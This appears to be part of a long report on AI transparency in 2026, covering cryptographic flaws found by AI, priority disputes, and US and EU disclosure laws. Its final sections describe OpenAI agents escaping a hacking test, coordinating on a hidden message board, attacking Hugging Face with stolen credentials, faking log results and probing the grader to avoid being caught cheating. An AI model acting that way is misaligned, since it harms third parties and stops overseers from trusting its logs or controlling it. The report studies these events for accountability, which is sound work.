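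Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had given the papers to several members of the panel, who used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. They expect someone to improve the attack soon but recommend continuing the move to the new standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also advised people who already use the standards to change nothing, and expected a full assessment to take weeks or months. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

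Anthropic also reported negative results, including that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. But the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, which outsiders cannot check by reading a proof. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much work they put into each.

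### Weaknesses that nobody may examine

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. They named no algorithm and published no method, so outsiders had nothing to check. The companies withheld these details because they could help attackers before defenders had replaced the affected systems. Both companies had expected to need several years to replace their own, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Their willingness to rush such a large job is some evidence that they believe the findings.

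Anthropic and OpenAI first told the US government about the encryption flaws their models had found. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries, and said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the cryptography that keeps sensitive information safe. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

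After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). This is the best confirmation the public has, because it comes from outside both the companies and the US government. But people cannot check the finding themselves or tell which of their own systems are at risk. Bitcoin, for example, relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it.

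The companies could offer stronger evidence without publishing the attack. If the attack is practical, they could break a test key made by an independent cryptographer, although this would reveal which algorithm is weak. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of their report, a short code calculated from the full text. Once they released the report, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the text existed when the companies published the fingerprint. This would not show that the findings were correct, but it would help settle disputes about who made them first.

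### Who found it first

Anthropic is already in one such dispute. In September it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access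 them, according to the *New York Times*' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

Both accounts could be true. Two teams searching similar databases can find the same enzymes, and a biologist can suggest a promising place to look without having read anyone's transcripts. Different records would test each explanation:

| Possible explanation | Records that would test it | Who would hold them |
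|---|---|---|
| Both teams found the system independently | Dated notes and drafts, and the agents' full logs | Each team |
| Claude learned of it in training | The training data and the dates of the Copenhagen conversations | Mostly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's staff read the conversations | A log of everyone who opened them | Anthropic |
| People steered the agents towards it | The prompts, earlier searches and staff messages | Anthropic |

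Anthropic could publish the prompts without exposing any user's data. It could also let an independent examiner search its other records in confidence and report only the answer. Until then, the Copenhagen researchers cannot prove what happened inside Anthropic, although they can prove when they did their own work.

A company's unpublished results can also disrupt other people's work. On 11 September Dor Minzer, an expert on unique games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to receive messages suggesting that he share any results he had at once, because OpenAI was rumoured to have a proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) reports that three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result. Ten days later OpenAI announced that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not release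 the proofs until October.

Mathematicians could make these races matter less. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends giving less credit for being first, especially when an AI model can find the proof with little work. It also recommends rewarding people who turn AI-generated proofs into readable mathematics, and continuing to value independent proofs that overlap with a model's. These changes would do more to protect careers than to settle who deserves credit for a discovery like the enzyme system.

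### Who can make the next discovery

Anyone with a suitable computer can check the Unique Games proof, but only OpenAI could use the same model to produce another. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives 28 August as the start of the model's training, so the company published results on 372 problems 39 days after it began training the model. Shlegeris's estimate that inside information is worth 2.5 months excludes early use of new models, which now seems very valuable, at least in mathematics.

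Many academics object to this inequality. AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) welcomed AGMAI's argument that companies would help the field more by giving all mathematicians equitable access. Hammersley acknowledges that private laboratories such as Bell Labs have long done important research, but asks how anyone outside the AI companies can now keep up. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter to fellow mathematicians, Gualtieri (2026) goes further and accuses the leading American AI companies of seeking "the privatization of all scientific inquiry".

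Equal access would not satisfy every critic. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published on 11 September (Tao, 2026). They argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that rushed announcements leave no time to explain new ideas or cite the people whose work led to them. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that mathematicians already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb (*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). His reply is a fair answer to the worry about understanding, but it does not address who gets to use the models.

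OpenAI says that it is working to release the model behind the October results, and that it needs to test internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. Stopping such tests, as AGMAI wants, would also mean losing findings like the cryptographic weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI discovered by testing unreleased models. Giving outside researchers access during the tests would preserve that benefit and reduce the companies' head start. The organisers of First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics, are trying something similar on a small scale. For their second round, they require access and transparency from any company that takes part, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. A company with a powerful internal model can avoid this requirement by publishing its own results instead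 of entering.

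## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

Mathematicians can ask AI companies to publish their prompts and failures, but only a law can force companies to publish anything. Since 2024, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information about their training data or safety work. Some of this information is public, but the more sensitive reports go to officials in confidence.

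| Law | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | When | What companies may withhold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use | A summary of training data, to the public | Since January 2026, before each release | Anything beyond a "high-level summary" | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, training data | Suppliers of general-purpose models | A summary on an official template, to the public | Since August 2025, at release; older models by August 2027 | Some details of licensed data | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
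| EU AI Act, safety | Suppliers of the most powerful models, normally those trained with over 10²⁵ calculations | Safety plans, test reports and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Sensitive details, but only from versions for the public | The same |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Safety plans and test summaries, to the public; incidents and internal risks, to the state | Since January 2026; incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets and security details | $1 million per violation |
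| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety plans, to the public; incidents, to the state | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Trade secrets and security details | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with €20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of €600 million. The same company would barely notice California's $1 million.

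### California's training-data law

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since January 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a summary of their training data on their websites, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, its size, when the company collected it, whether the company bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt.

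Legislators weakened the bill after opponents complained about trade secrets and technical feasibility (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). They replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed companies to give sizes as ranges, and limited the law to generative AI. Shen and colleagues conclude that the final version does not guarantee enough information to protect consumers, the bill's original purpose.

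AB 2013 sets no penalty, but California could enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law. As of January, the attorney general had not enforced it or explained how detailed a summary must be, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

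### The European template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives companies a form for describing their use of public and private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data (which other AI models generated), and their removal of illegal content. A large company must list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. A newspaper can look for its own website on that list, but the company may have crawled the site without listing it.

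The form is much vaguer about size. For text, a company chooses between under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so OLMo 3, with about 6 trillion tokens, would be in the same category as a model trained on a thousandth as much. Maynard, a blogger who compared 11 completed forms, thinks any value they have comes from reading them side by side.

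According to the law firm Slaughter and May, companies must publish the summary on their official website and wherever they distribute the model, but can give less detail about licensed data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that the Commission will not check the contents of the data, but can act on complaints and on warnings from a panel of independent scientists.

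The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could not enforce it for another year. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that both companies published only very brief descriptions of their data, much as they had for earlier models. Tech Policy Press suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

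Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) carried out the main study of compliance, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template. They scored all five on up to 242 questions, giving more weight to the important ones. The "transparency" score measures whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the "usefulness" score measures whether people can find and understand them.

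| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The scores mostly measure how well each developer filled in the template, because outsiders can rarely compare the answers with the actual data. Bria AI did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", though its document may not have been intended as an official summary.

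By the time enforcement began in August, the same team had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The researchers had trouble finding even those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, which were on separate web pages. The lab later raised its count of published summaries to 80, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* notes that the AI Office is reportedly investigating compliance. Better searching may explain some of the increase. Still, at least five of the six large companies that had published nothing in January had published summaries by the time the EU could fine them, which suggests that the threat of a fine made a difference.

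### What the data statements reveal

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists four broad sources: publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It puts the total at "trillions of tokens". The statement covers all of OpenAI's public systems together, so a researcher cannot tell which data went into which model.

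Google's California statement covers products from advertising to YouTube. According to Shen and colleagues, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information or aggregate information about consumers. This is more direct than OpenAI's description, but a writer still cannot find out whether Google used a particular book. Anthropic provided the most detail of the three, including some information about how it obtained and processed its data.

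OpenAI's European disclosure, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. A researcher who finds the same flaw in GPT-6 Astra and an older OpenAI model can therefore rule out the explanation that the newer model was built from the older one's weights. But the summary also covers every later release of GPT-6 Astra, so it may not show what data OpenAI adds in those releases.

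Smaller developers can be more specific. SpeakLeash states in its summary that Bielik is a fine-tuned Mistral model and that Bielik's data includes Polish and EU legal material and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. A researcher could use these details to choose tests for the model. However, SpeakLeash lost points for referring readers to other papers for the names of the public datasets it used.

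An illustrator may not be able to tell from a California summary whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. Popular AI points out that the summary may give a source and a range of dates to check, but the law does not require a searchable list of works. Shen and colleagues describe an intermediate option in which anyone could submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data, without seeing the rest.

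Lawsuits can provide more access than these laws do. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a US court allowed the owners of the disputed works to inspect training data. But an inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations.

Some politicians want to require much more disclosure. A European Parliament report calls for a list of every copyrighted work used in training, and the proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would make US developers publish records of the data they use for training and for answering questions. Under either proposal, a writer could prove that a company had used a book, but *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) observes that neither would reveal how much a particular work influenced a model's outputs.

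### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued to block California's law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow. It has nevertheless published its own statement, which, like OpenAI's, names only broad groups of data.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property. The owner must have had good reason to expect the information to stay secret. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's claim is stronger for models released before California passed the law in September 2024, because the company had no warning when it collected the data. In its appeal, xAI added that even a partial list of sources could show competitors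 what data to collect.

California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Jesus Bernal, similarly criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". The published statements also weaken xAI's case, because if California accepts a summary as general as OpenAI's, xAI can comply without revealing much.

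The free-speech claim could affect many more laws. It depends on which of three tests the courts apply:

| Test | What California would have to show | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
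| Relaxed review | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information and does not impose an undue burden | California |

xAI argues that California wants to influence what Grok says, and points to a statement about biased training data. Bernal found that the statement came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law regulates a model's answers. He saw the summaries as commercial information, which might tell a customer, for example, whether a model had trained on certain medical data.

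On 4 March 2026 Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech but had not shown that it was likely to win. He also rejected xAI's vagueness argument for now, noting that the company had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself had said was generally not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California says that the summaries help people compare products and identify possible sources of bias. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which supports the state, adds that people need this information as citizens too,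 because a few large companies control what the public knows about AI.

The published statements are vague, which helps California on trade secrets but makes it harder for the state to show that the law informs customers. Nobody could tell from OpenAI's summary, for example, whether its models had been trained on particular medical data.

The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The decision will settle only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the case, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling on free speech could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who helped write a brief against xAI, expects California to win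 but worries that repeated lawsuits could keep taking disclosure laws in and out of force.

### Safety reports for the public and for officials

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card. A large developer that did the same today with a model above the threshold would break the law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report such risks.

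The public does not see everything that companies report under SB 53. About every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. AB 2013 and the EU's training-data rules apply only once a company makes a model available, so these summaries may be the only legally required reports on models that are used only internally. The summaries and reports of individual incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will combine the figures and leave out company names.

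SB 53 also lets companies redact the documents they publish, removing trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the full version for five years. No official has to approve the redactions first. Because the redactions are labelled, readers at least know that the missing information exists.

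New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its published framework, which readers of the framework cannot do.

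In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their safety duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish shortened versions where these would help others to reduce risks, and can leave out commercial secrets and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Companies can choose which chapters to sign. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed the safety chapter but not the transparency chapter.

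Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies. It can therefore check what developers tell it, but the public may not see the results.

### Whether the laws covered the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that this did not trigger any mandatory report, because SB 53 covers only a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

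| Kind of incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No reported harm of this kind |
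| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | The agents escaped, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the agents were in an evaluation |

The fourth kind comes closest to applying. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer might argue that the exception did not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The first and third kinds apply only if someone is hurt, so a company can lose control of its agents without having to tell the state.

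New York's shorter deadline would make no difference for an event that falls outside the definition. The EU code is broader. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days. This seems to cover the attack, but the report would go to the AI Office and not to the public. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). That question may soon be tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

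OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that nobody had noticed at the time. Even a broad reporting law would not have produced a prompt report, because Anthropic did not yet know about the break-ins.

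### The FRONTIER Act

Freedman and Hadfield support a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), that tries to address this problem. Under the bill, the federal government would license "independent verification organisations", whose experts would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They compare these organisations to financial auditors and expect them to make insurance against AI accidents possible, because insurers currently have no independent evidence to base prices on.

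The bill was a proposal when they wrote in August, and Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals in late November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Freedman and Hadfield want a market for verification, but if developers can choose and pay their own verifiers, a strict verifier may lose business, as a strict financial auditor may. Arena faces similar pressure because it sells services to companies that it ranks. The reliability of verification would therefore depend heavily on how carefully the government awarded and withdrew licences.

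### The case against disclosure laws

Critics say these laws impose costs on developers who pose little danger. AB 2013 has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may cover businesses that materially modify someone else's model. During the debate over the bill, some opponents wanted it to apply only to high-risk AI.

Writing a summary need not be expensive, though. The EU template is six pages long, and the highest score in Blankvoort and colleagues' study went to a publicly funded project. The safety laws also exclude most small developers. OLMo 3, for example, is far below SB 53's computing threshold. Such thresholds are easy to apply but can become outdated as smaller models grow more capable, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments review them regularly.

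The risk of giving away valuable information depends on how detailed a disclosure is. A rival learns almost nothing from the fact that OpenAI uses public and synthetic data, but might benefit from the list of web domains in the EU's template. That list is also one of the most useful parts of the template for publishers, who need to know which companies have copied their work. Confidential reports to officials protect companies better, but an agency that stores them for several developers becomes an attractive target for spies.

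The most convincing objection is that companies may comply with the law by producing documents that contain little useful information. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research on 18 disclosure policies, which found that poor information and loopholes often made the policies ineffective. Other scholars they cite argue that most people neither understand nor use the information companies must disclose. Journalists and researchers can read the documents on the public's behalf, but they need a way to check them. Asking a model questions will not reliably expose a false statement about its training data.

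Shen and colleagues suggest technical ways to make false statements riskier. Writers could plant unusual phrases in their work and then test whether a model learned them. A developer could also record a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training, so that an inspector could later confirm that nobody had swapped the data. But changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so this method cannot show whether a company trained on a lightly edited copy of somebody's work.

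## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Although SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the company let three outside researchers study the agents' records at its offices. The researchers published much that OpenAI had not, but OpenAI set the limits of their investigation and could remove material from their report.

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal-only model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of problems in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. Many found ways to communicate and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's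 systems and took credentials, private data and code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI, its staff found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public the next day.

### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms the three investigators agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

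The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

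METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. That is 400 times the maximum that OpenAI's free-credit programme offered other outside researchers.

### Too much for people to read

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

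Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if the average transcript were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 30 years to read them all. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, mainly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check.

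Wijk and colleagues call the assistants "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, an assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

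The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but could not rule it out. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's computers, could have repeated some of the searches without sending the transcripts to a competitor.

### How wider data changed the findings

The investigators' conclusions depended heavily on how much OpenAI had given them by each visit. The 70,000 messages and files appear as 1.2 million entries on the board because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

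| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then 285 | 150,000, then 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | What kinds of message the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how well they coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | How the agents' joint projects developed, who led them, and that agents had faked some of their records |

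OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the first visit, the investigators asked for a broader set, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing one because collecting more would take much longer.

During the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them transcripts from all the agents that a simple search had linked to the board.

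With the new set, the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, though six of those matches were less exact than the rest. One miss in 100 implies, with 95% confidence, that agents outside the set wrote less than about 5% of the messages. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, so the investigators think they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The extra data also showed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. The investigators had mistaken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

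### What the public learned from the outsiders

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, when the earlier impression had been that there were one or two. About 1,200 agents had used the message board.

The investigators also explained the motive differently from OpenAI, which describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they searched Hugging Face's systems mainly for information about the scorer. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating in this way, so the agents could have passed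 by simply submitting the flags.

To test this explanation, the AI assistants labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack at its busiest. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The agents already had a way to produce the flags when they attacked, which is better evidence for the explanation.

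The two reports also seem to conflict over whether agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI supplied, the investigators found false results for commands agents had run. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI may have meant only attempts to change existing logs, or only attempts during training, but it does not say so. The difference matters to anyone who relies on such logs to monitor agents.

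Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it anyway. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did, so a company that relied on its agents to report each other's misconduct would have received no warning.

### What only OpenAI could tell

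OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. That report drew on the outside investigation, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Period | Mostly 7–13 July | April to late July |
| Subject | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together | The course of the attack, missed warnings, causes in training, and remedies |
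| Evidence shown | Agents' messages and reasoning, charts, and methods | Mostly description, with a timeline and a few charts |

OpenAI acknowledges that it missed several warnings, some of which could have led to an earlier response. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

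OpenAI also searched its training records, which the outsiders could not do. It found that during one training run the main model increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to use, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. Difficult problems made this behavior worse. Of the 898 problems in ExploitGym, the 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board.

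Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's developers, who say that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because models may have "solved" some of the impossible problems another way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained its flag.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's report disappointing because it contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions but do not quote them either.

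### What OpenAI could keep out

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought in a private version for OpenAI, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and figures such as the exact length of the transcripts.

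Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This helps readers more than silent redaction would, but readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

The agreed scope left out more than the redactions did, because it did not let the investigators assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or planned remedies. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the investigators had no mandate to test that claim.

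The end date of 13 July excluded another serious event on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own computing systems. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and the transcripts support this. The limit is sensible for a study of that attack, but it leaves the public with only OpenAI's account of what happened inside OpenAI.

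### Access to the main model

Critics complained, correctly, that the investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this internal-only model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They could read its transcripts but not run it, though they could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%.

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the main model either. Its timeline supports this, since the company stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before it reached the agreement with METR. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. OpenAI therefore does not seem to have withdrawn the model to obstruct the investigation, and it had an obvious safety reason for withdrawing it.

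But OpenAI had moved the model to restricted storage rather than deleting it, so the company could have restored a copy for supervised experiments. Without such experiments, the investigators could not change the instructions or the test and see whether the model still attacked. They could describe the reasons the agents had written down, but not test whether those reasons had caused the behaviour.

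### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argue that this investigation does not count as independent. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the records and the AI assistants, and could remove text. It can also refuse to invite METR next time. Some want outsiders to have the powers and editorial freedom of air-crash investigators, and want the law to require such investigations after serious incidents if companies do not agree to them.

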